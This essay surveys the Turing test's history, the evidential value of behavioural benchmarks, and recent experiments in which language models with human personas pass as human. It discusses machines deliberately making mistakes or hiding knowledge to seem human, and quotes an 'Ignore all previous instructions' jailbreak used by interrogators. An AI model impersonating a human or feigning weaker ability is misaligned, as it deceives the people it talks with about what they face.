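# What the Turing test and other behavioural benchmarks show about AI progress and catastrophic risk

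## What is the Turing test, and what can a behavioural test measure?

In the Turing test, a human interrogator converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. For decades no program came close to passing. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass as human in conversations of five and fifteen minutes.

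The Turing test is a behavioural benchmark, which means it scores a system only on its observable outputs, under fixed rules. A written examination works the same way, since the marker sees the candidate's answers but not the thinking behind them. This is convenient for AI because nobody needs to understand a system to score it. Turing wanted to admit a machine "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", which is a fair description of today's language models.

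People use benchmark results to judge what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and how dangerous they may become. The most serious dangers are called catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of humanity losing control of its future. Turing raised the possibility of such a loss of control in the early 1950s.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. Everyone types, so C can't identify them by voice. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about hair length, for example, A may describe a woman's haircut. B tries to help C, and probably does best by telling the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen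 to him!", but this doesn't help, because A can type the same words.

Now a machine takes A's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman, and he replaces "Can machines think?" with that question. The original standard therefore compares two error rates. Later in the paper, a man takes B's part, and most people who have run the test since have left gender out. In their versions, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

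Typing also hides looks and voice while letting the interrogator ask about any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, which the witness declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but elsewhere in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine.

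Turing thought that failing the test proved little. A machine might think very differently from a person and so play the imitation game badly. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also interprets him as saying that a pass gives good grounds for supposing intelligence, but that many intelligent things might never pass.

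Researchers now run the game in two forms. In the three-party test, the interrogator questions a machine and a person together and must say which is the person. Results are usually reported as the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. A win rate of 50% means the interrogators do no better than chance. In the two-party test, the interrogator questions one partner and judges whether it is human. This form also goes back to Turing. In his 1950 paper, he likened the game without player B to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In a 1952 BBC broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that makes many judgements and sometimes judges a real man instead of a machine.

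The two-party form is simpler to run, but its results are harder to interpret. The judge has only one partner and nobody to compare it with, so the verdict depends partly on how suspicious the judge is. A judge who calls every partner a machine will catch every machine but be wrong about every human. A two-party score therefore needs to be read alongside how often the same judges correctly identify humans. The three-party form largely removes this problem because the judge must choose which of two partners is the human.

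### A forecast that became a pass mark

The paper's most famous number comes from a forecast. Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This means the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

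Many later writers mistook the 30% figure for the test's pass mark. The University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 33% of 30 judges, or ten people. The organisers required "more than 30%", so nine would not have been enough. Researchers have also used the figure. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), for example, refers to "Turing's criterion of being misidentified 30% of the time".

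The computer scientist Stuart Shieber immediately objected to the Reading announcement. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), he argued that the test requires judges to do no better than chance in an open-ended conversation, and that Turing had only predicted success at a much easier task. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) also treat the five-minute figure as part of Turing's forecast, not his criterion. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing said in 1952 that it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass, which supports this distinction. He may have become more pessimistic in the two years since his forecast, but it seems likelier that he had a harder target in mind than the forecast's five minutes and 30%.

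Turing's paper compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, so Shieber's standard of pure chance does not quite match its wording either. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with a man in this role at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. The interrogators were right in 16 of them, or 43%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing with so few games. So for practical purposes, a 50% win rate, unlike 30%, looks like a reasonable stand-in for Turing's comparison.

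### A practical test or a thought experiment?

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) rejects the assumption made so far that Turing wanted someone to run the test. It argues that he devised a thought experiment to show what digital computers could in principle do, and that its proper use was to give the young field of AI a standard to aim at.

Some of the evidence that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment is how loosely his paper describes it. The players change from man and woman to machine and woman, then machine and machine, then machine and man, and Turing never fixes the number of interrogators. Critics have called this sloppy design, but Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, sees in it the method that the physicist Ernst Mach described, in which the thinker varies the conditions step by step and checks whether the idea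 still holds. Mach's example is a falling stone, imagined as dropping from greater and greater heights until it has become the moon. Turing also considers trying the experiment "straight away", but answers that he is asking whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well".

The rest of the evidence is historical. Before 1950 Turing preferred chess as a testing ground for machine intelligence. In 1949 two colleagues at Manchester attacked his views. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be written down, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that speech sets the human mind apart. Jefferson also imagined a mechanical tortoise in the company of a real one, which would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". In Gonçalves's reconstruction, Turing adopted conversation and included the genuine player B, who exposes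 the impostor by comparison, as concessions to these opponents. The founders of AI seem to have understood the game in a similar way. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their co-authors defined their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and they never tried to stage a contest.

But Turing himself wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads this as rhetoric meant to encourage research on machines that learn. Temtsin and colleagues take it literally and argue that nobody can accept or dismiss the test until someone has followed Turing's instructions. They say earlier experimenters added their own time limits and left out the man-woman game Turing specified. When Temtsin's team ran the full procedure with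 GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, only one interrogator in 37 took it for the human.

The historical case that Turing meant the test as a thought experiment is good. Gonçalves's further claim that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it to pass is weaker. It would disqualify most of the chatbots that have entered contests, and arguably also a language model instructed to play a human character. The claim relies on a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produce an intended structure. But in his 1950 paper he discusses, without objection, a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes calculated mistakes, and near the end he describes the remaining problem as finding out how to programme machines to play. Turing apparently held both views. Whatever he intended, the value of the modern experiments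 as evidence depends on their design.

### What a result is evidence of

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. For example, a driving test with a single fixed route might sort good drivers from bad ones fairly well in its first year. If driving schools then learned the route and their pupils rehearsed it, the pass rate would climb without the pupils driving any better.

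The result of a Turing test depends on the judges as well as the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which describes a version of the test in Finnish, treats the judges as succeeding when their ability to spot an outsider exceeds the imitator's fluency. On this account, the same model could pass with one set of judges and fail with another. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) raises the possibility that a pass reveals the limits of the interrogator more than the intelligence of the machine, and points out that the standard test cannot separate the two. It proposes using both people and AI systems as interrogators. If some interrogators can detect a difference between human and machine that others miss, that difference exists even when the machine passes with the others.

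Construct validity also depends on what the test is meant to measure. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) uses the test to find out whether people can tell when they are talking to a machine, rather than to measure intelligence. The objections above mostly do not apply to that use, because human judges' mistakes, which make the test a worse measure of intelligence, are what someone worried about impersonation needs to study.

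The strength of a piece of evidence has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio. It states how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(result, if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose that 90% of safe drivers and 30% of unsafe drivers pass the driving test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, in favour of the driver being safe. It triples the odds, so someone who thought the driver equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the odds of safe at three to one. A fail has a ratio of 10/70, which multiplies the odds of unsafe by seven, so with these figures a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. If the unsafe drivers rehearse the route and 90% of them pass too, the ratio for a pass drops to 1, and a pass is no longer evidence that a driver is safe.

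Nobody has comparable figures for the hypothesis that a machine is intelligent, and Turing offered none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that success in the game should raise confidence by an amount that depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogators and of the human rival, and the number of games. One short win against novices might raise confidence a little, while many long wins against experts should raise it a lot.

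### From scores to abilities, pace and risk

People draw three inferences from behavioural benchmarks:

- from a score to an ability (the system did well on the test, so it can do what the test is about);
- from a series of scores to the pace of AI progress (scores rose this fast, so AI is advancing this fast);
- from a score or a series to risk (the system can do this, or soon will, so a catastrophe is more likely, or less).

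Each concerns a different hypothesis and so has its own likelihood ratio. The same result can be nearly conclusive for one and useless for another.

In chess, for example, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. We can infer ability from this result about as firmly as from any test score, because beating the champion is playing chess well. We can infer the pace of AI progress much less firmly. McCarthy, whose comments Gonçalves recounts, complained that chess programs had advanced by replacing expert rules of thumb with brute computation, using millions of times more of it than a human player does. On his view, the rising scores reflected faster hardware and were little evidence of progress towards machines that think. McCarthy may have underrated computation, since Turing had suspected that the gap between machine and brain was "largely a quantitative matter",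 and the later success of language models owes a great deal to scale. As for risk, Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so its victory gave no direct reason to fear it.

The chatbot Eugene Goostman is nearly the opposite case. It deceived ten judges, and from this the University of Reading drew conclusions about ability, progress and risk: a machine had passed Turing's test, computing had reached a historic milestone, and the public should take the result as "a wake-up call to cybercrime". The program posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, whose age excused his ignorance, and according to *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* it relied on tricks that chatbots had used since the 1960s. If so, the score showed neither an ability to think nor any recent progress. The warning about crime could still be right, because a swindler who uses such a program on thousands of strangers needs only a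 few of them to believe it, and the program does not need to understand anything it says. Fraud is far short of catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to larger harms.

A benchmark can also measure the pace of progress correctly when it misstates the level of ability. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos heavy still shows how much weight its owner has lost. Similarly, a benchmark with questions easier than real work overstates what every system can do, but it may track improvement accurately if the error stays the same size. When developers start training their systems on questions like those in the test, the error grows from year to year, and the benchmark overstates the rate of improvement too.

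## Why did Turing-test results barely move for half a century?

For almost fifty years after the first chatbot appeared, the programs that entered Turing tests failed under careful questioning, and the more successful ones still used that first chatbot's methods. Other branches of AI advanced a great deal in the same period. Some people have dismissed the risks of AI because programs did so poorly on the test, so the reason for those poor results matters.

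### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. He compared the program to a foreigner who catches only two or three words of a sentence but wants to seem interested (Weizenbaum, 1966). ELIZA scans the user's sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries to fit the sentence to a template attached to it. The template "(0 YOU 0 ME)", in which 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule discards the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

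In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user complains that men are all alike, and ELIZA asks "IN WHAT WAY?" The user says a boyfriend prompted the visit, and ELIZA answers "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Weizenbaum made the program talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and a user can read the same kind of understanding into ELIZA's replies.

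Weizenbaum did not write ELIZA to pass Turing's test. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, not a chatbot. The original program then disappeared for over fifty years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how the code was found in Weizenbaum's archives and made to run again on an emulator.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a model of infantile autism that never replied, and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

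PARRY's success is weak evidence of progress because judges were comparing it with paranoid patients, who also dodge questions. Suppose a program dodges 90% of simple questions and an ordinary adult dodges 3%. Each dodge then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the speaker being the program, so two or three are enough for a judge to identify it. If the human is instead a paranoid patient who dodges 60% of questions, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the judge learns almost nothing from each dodge, even though the program has not improved.

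### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, endowed an annual Turing-test contest that first took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organisers knew no program had the slightest chance in an open conversation, so they made the test easier. Each program or person talked about a single topic, and the judges had to avoid "trickery or guile". Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Each judge then ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the programs ended and the people began.

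On average the judges ranked both people above all the programs, but five of the ten classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a machine for a person in 8 of 60 judgments. Three judges also mistook one of the people, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She was answering questions about Shakespeare, and at least one of the three reasoned that no human would know so much about him.

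Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. When a judge wrote "I can't say I understand the question" and added a remark about poets, the program used ELIZA's method of repeating the user's words. It replied "How do you know you can t say you understand the question" and copied out the rest. The choice of topic made the program hard to fault, since any nonsense it produced was in character. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for spotting the loophole.

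Shieber mainly criticised the rules for restricting the topic of conversation without making the task any smaller. A program can handle a limited task such as withdrawing money from a bank account, but a chat about finance can lead to almost any question. In his example, a judge whose topic is Washington, DC may surely ask whether the city has a zoo, but it is unclear whether the judge may then ask if the zoo has many marmosets. The referees could not agree on where such a topic ended.

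*Human-Computer Conversation* describes two winners from the late 1990s, after the contest had dropped its topic limits. CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, expressed strong views on Bill Clinton. The 1998 winner claimed to be a fourteen-year-old girl marooned on a desert island and appealing for help over the web, a persona that would make strange replies easier to excuse.

At the 2008 contest, held at the University of Reading, each judge had five minutes to question two partners at once. In *Turing's Imitation Game* (2009), three of the judges, Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, report that one or two questions usually exposed the machine, and they describe the field's record as "half a century of failures and more or less zero progress". Floridi opened with "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human replied that the conversation should not have mentioned bodily interactions. The program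 Jabberwacky replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." The winner, Elbot, still convinced 3 of the 12 interrogators. Floridi and colleagues blamed judges who had wasted their turns on questions such as "do you believe in God?", because a yes or no answer doesn't distinguish a person from a machine.

The contest's organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, then checked the transcripts. Their reply, *Hidden Interlocutor Misidentification in Practical Turing Tests*, reports that the three critics had judged nine tests and got fewer than 56% right, which means five. In the other four, they had mistaken machines for people or people for machines without noticing. This seriously weakens the claim that good questions made the test easy, though nine tests is a small sample. Jabberwacky's answer about eternity was still a bad one, regardless of the judges' mistakes.

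### Eugene Goostman

Warwick and Shah also ran the 2014 event at which Eugene Goostman won over ten of thirty judges. Five programs took part in 150 paired tests of five minutes each, so a judge had about two and a half minutes for each partner. Judges could also answer "unsure", and an "unsure" about the machine counted in its favour (Warwick and Shah, 2015, *Can machines think?*).

Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old from Odessa, so judges could excuse his bad grammar because he was foreign and his ignorance because he was young. When a judge asked how heavy he was, Goostman said, "My grandfather taught me not to disclose non-solicited information about myself", and then asked where the judge was from. Deflection like this uses up the time and makes the judge do the talking. That judge was a robotics expert and still marked Goostman as human.

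The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his exchange with an online version of the program in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*. He first asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and Goostman answered, "I can't make a choice right now. I should think it out later." When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Aaronson pointed out that thirteen-year-old boys know the answer.

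*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) objects to this kind of demonstration because the questioner already knows that the partner is a bot, unlike a judge in a real test. That knowledge does change how people ask questions. But a judge without it could also ask about the shoebox, and the reply would look just as odd.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad attacked the pass on other grounds. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2019) argues that a machine must really have the verbal capacities of a person, for a lifetime if need be, and that the share of people it fools in five minutes is irrelevant. This standard is much stricter than Shieber's, and no experiment of practical length could show that a machine had met it.

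The organisers, Warwick and Shah, claimed less for the result than the headlines did. In the same defence of the pass, they deny that the test measures human-level intelligence and concede that a twenty-minute version would have been extremely difficult for the programs of the day. They also describe a 2014 conversation in which the program Cleverbot sent nothing at all, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge marked it "unsure", which gave the machine a point.

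The organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014) gives Goostman's score at a 2012 event as 29%. Chance could easily account for the rise in the best results from Elbot's 25% in 2008 (3 judges out of 12) to Goostman's 33% in 2014 (10 out of 30). Over a longer period the best results fell, from chance level for PARRY in 1972 and five judges out of ten for Weintraub in 1991 to a third for Goostman. The restrictions on the conversation probably explain more of this fall than the quality of the programs does.

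### Meanwhile, in the rest of AI

IBM's Deep Blue won its chess match in 1997. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and allusions. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

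Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the first Loebner contest, was aware of the contrast before most of this had happened. In his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), he admitted that by some measures chatbots had made "relatively little progress since ELIZA", but he also listed Deep Blue, programs that recognised objects in photographs, and five driverless vehicles that had crossed 132 miles of the Nevada desert in 2005. Aaronson wrote that judging AI by chatbot contests was like judging the progress of mathematics by how fast people can multiply four-digit numbers in their heads.

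### Amateurs, springs and feathers

Results barely moved partly because few professional researchers competed. Shieber reports that the first Loebner entrants were almost all amateurs, with Colby an exception. Professionals had little reason to enter, since the winner received $1,500 and researchers thought that working on the prize did not advance their field. The pattern continued in 2012, when IBM's Watson team declined an invitation to that year's event. The organisers noted that Watson was not built for conversation.

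The absence of professionals explains why the entries looked so old-fashioned, but not why a pass was out of reach. Watson was among the best language systems in the world, and it could not chat. Had every leading laboratory entered in 1991 or 2012, the scores might have been somewhat better, but nobody then knew how to build a program that could talk sensibly about whatever subject came up.

The prize also encouraged the wrong work. Shieber imagined a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever gets highest. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight. Epstein had drawn much the same conclusion about AI after the 1991 contest, comparing the entries with ELIZA. In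 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy. The marooned girl and the boy from Odessa suggest that programs were still relying on tricks years later.

Shieber saw the same drift among professional researchers at the Message Understanding Conferences, where groups competing on narrow language tasks turned increasingly to keyword-spotting and templates. He concluded that any behavioural test easy enough for the technology of the time would reward such tricks.

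Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that researchers were right to stay away from the test because imitating people was the wrong goal. They said the test calls for "an artificial con artist". To win the three-party game, a machine has to make the judge believe that the real human is the machine. It must hide any talent that people lack and constantly monitor the impression it is making. One program that won the Loebner Prize deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed.

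Hayes and Ford also compared AI with flight. For centuries inventors imitated birds, with beaks, feathers and flapping wings, and they progressed rapidly only after they stopped copying birds and worked separately on lift, power and stability. Aircraft cannot land on a branch, but nobody considers that a flaw. Hayes and Ford wanted AI to produce useful machines with strengths humans lack, and thought a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless".

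Hayes and Ford's view fits the record up to 2016 very well. Chess and Go programs succeeded without resembling people, and their success did not make programs better at conversation. The view fits later events less well, because language models first learn to predict text written by people, a form of imitation, and have become both convincing conversationalists and widely useful tools. Hayes and Ford were right about the contests of their day, but they were too quick to assume that imitation would not lead to useful systems.

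The judges had also changed. Some early users found ELIZA quite human-like, but by the time of the Loebner contests, the first hint of an ELIZA-style reply gave a program away. The test compares machines with human expectations, and as these rose, a program had to improve just to fool the same share of informed people.

### Gains that a pass/fail test hides

Hayes and Ford also objected that the test cannot measure partial progress. In Turing's original game, they observed, a man who seemed unfeminine in only 10% of what he said would almost always lose. Similarly, a program might go from making sense in a tenth of its replies to making sense in nine tenths and still lose nearly every game.

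A simple model, with invented numbers, makes this more precise. Let *x* be a machine's ability relative to the pass mark, so that at *x* = 0 the machine is exactly as convincing as its human rival. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, turns ability into a win rate:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

In this example, ability starts at −6 and rises by a steady 0.2 every year. Real win rates don't fall as low as this curve, because interrogators make mistakes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that even ELIZA won 23% of its games in a recent experiment. The last column of the table allows for such mistakes by assuming that interrogators guess at random in 40% of games. Half of those guesses favour the machine, so its win rate cannot fall below 20%.

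| Year | Ability (*x*) | Win rate | Win rate with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10 | −4 | 2% | 21% |
| 20 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | +1 | 73% | 64% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each of the first three decades, but the win rate gains about 2 percentage points in the first, 10 in the second and 38 in the third. Someone who extended the second decade's trend in a straight line would forecast a win rate of 22% for year 30, but the machine would pass the test that year.

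Guessing makes the early gains even harder to see. In the last column, twenty years of steady improvement add only seven points. With thirty judges, as in 2014, a score typically varies by seven or eight points through luck, and the 2008 contest had only twelve. Contests this small could not have detected such progress even if the rules and the judges had stayed the same.

The model shows that flat scores are compatible with steady progress, but not that the contest programs were making any. Goostman's dodges in 2014 look so much like ELIZA's that these programs had probably improved very little since ELIZA. The progress that the scores missed was more likely in research the contests never tested, such as the work on neural networks that led to language models. If so, the low scores were good evidence that no entrant could yet converse like a person, but they gave very little indication of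 how many years it would take before one could.

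## What did experiments with language models find?

Language models went from narrowly failing the Turing test to clearly passing it in about eighteen months. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran most of the experiments that show this, starting with the two-party test in October 2023.

Their first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tried GPT-4 with several sets of instructions. With the best of these, interrogators judged it human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people, as Wellyanto and colleagues recount. In the follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Jones and Bergen counted 54% as a pass because it is about what coin-flipping would produce. But interrogators judged real people human noticeably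 more often than GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, and the title slightly overstates the result.

A much larger two-party experiment was an online game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players correctly identified their partner as a human or a bot 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

The three-party test, in which the interrogator compares the machine directly with a person, is usually harder for the machine. When other researchers tried it with older language models, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

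### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen released their own three-party study as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university (average age 21), who earned course credit, and then repeated the experiment with 158 people (average age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered both studies, filing their hypotheses in advance so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results.

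Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, wrote first in each, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if they had decided, the interrogator judged which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not give it away. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical verdict rested on about four replies from each witness.

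Jones and Bergen used a basic prompt to tell every language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included information a human participant would have, such as the rules, recent news, and the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. Some models also received a persona prompt, with instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

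The researchers tested GPT-4.5, then a recent OpenAI model, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta, each with and without the persona. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only without it. They also tested ELIZA, which follows fixed rules and so needs no prompt. The table gives the win rates.

| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
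| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic only | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic only | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic only | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4o had the lowest win rate, at 21%, but it was tested without a persona. That probably explains most of the gap between it and GPT-4.5, a model one generation newer, which won 73% of the time with a persona and only 36% without one. The persona also raised LLaMa's win rate by 18 percentage points. In an earlier two-party test, interrogators judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona.

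### How firm are the passes?

A machine passes when interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a human, which is hard to prove. If an experiment finds no difference between the two, interrogators may really be unable to tell them apart, or the experiment may have been too small or too poorly run to detect a difference. For example, any program would pass if the interrogators clicked at random.

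The experiment included ELIZA to check that interrogators weren't clicking at random. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won fewer than a quarter. So the interrogators were paying enough attention to recognise a weak machine, at least most of the time.

The size of the experiment matters more for LLaMa's results than for GPT-4.5's. With the persona, LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates as judges. That is statistically compatible with a true win rate of 50%, but also with one of about 36%, at which the undergraduates would identify the human in nearly two games out of three. With Prolific workers as judges, even GPT-4.5 without the persona was not significantly below chance, with a win rate of 42%. So LLaMa's pass with the undergraduates is weak, although its 65% win rate with the Prolific workers was significantly above chance.

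Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, instead of the real person, in 74 of 107 games in the first study and 111 of 147 in the second. If they had been guessing at random, the probability of a result that far from 50% would be below one in a thousand in each study, so GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference.

Interrogators who judge GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time can tell it from a person, but they mislabel the two. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than actual people did. They also concede that the contest was uneven in that nobody coached the human witnesses, who might have matched the model if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

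### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and sums. The interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half of games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. (A game could count under several headings.)

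The questions most associated with correct verdicts were not the popular ones. Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model drop its instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions". They were less accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily write about either. However, few interrogators used the bizarre questions, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with.

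When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Their verdicts were more accurate when they pointed to how a witness handled questions, or to something the witness did not know. One interrogator correctly judged a witness to be human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing suggested that a machine would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass as human, and a language model now has to hide how much it knows for the same reason.

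ELIZA also won partly because of what people expected of AI. Some interrogators picked it as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. By 2025 people associated AI with being polite, fluent and helpful, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, was none of these.

The undergraduates asked more about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers did, but that can't be the main reason they were more accurate, because they did better with almost every kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human witnesses, and could check who knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. Even so, the students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student more than two thirds of the time.

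### Would longer games expose the models?

After the preprint appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the test was too easy to pass because the judges were untrained, the games were short, and the winning model had been coached to adopt a character. He argued that fooling many people for a few minutes does not mean that a machine could "fool a trained judge for hours". In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly spotting problems in the experiment's details.

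The original data partly supported the complaint about time, since interrogators facing LLaMa in the five-minute games were more often right when the conversation lasted longer. Jones and Bergen therefore preregistered a third study with fifteen-minute games that interrogators could not end early. It had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona prompt.

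GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again. GPT-5's margin over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant, and LLaMa's was not significant.

Tripling the time may have helped the interrogators, but LLaMa still won more than half the time. With the same prompt and the same kind of participants as in the earlier Prolific study, its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both favour the interrogators. If longer conversations do help them, an hour might be enough to bring LLaMa below 50%. However, within the fifteen-minute study, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest tests lasting an hour or more, and until someone runs them, Marcus's point about hours of questioning remains unanswered.

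### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

In a New Zealand experiment, only one interrogator in 37 took GPT-4-Turbo for the human, which seems to contradict the results of other tests. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the five-minute limit in those tests. Their own participants sat in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury, and interrogators stopped when they felt ready. Games with the machine took about 14 minutes on average, and games between a man and a woman took about 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

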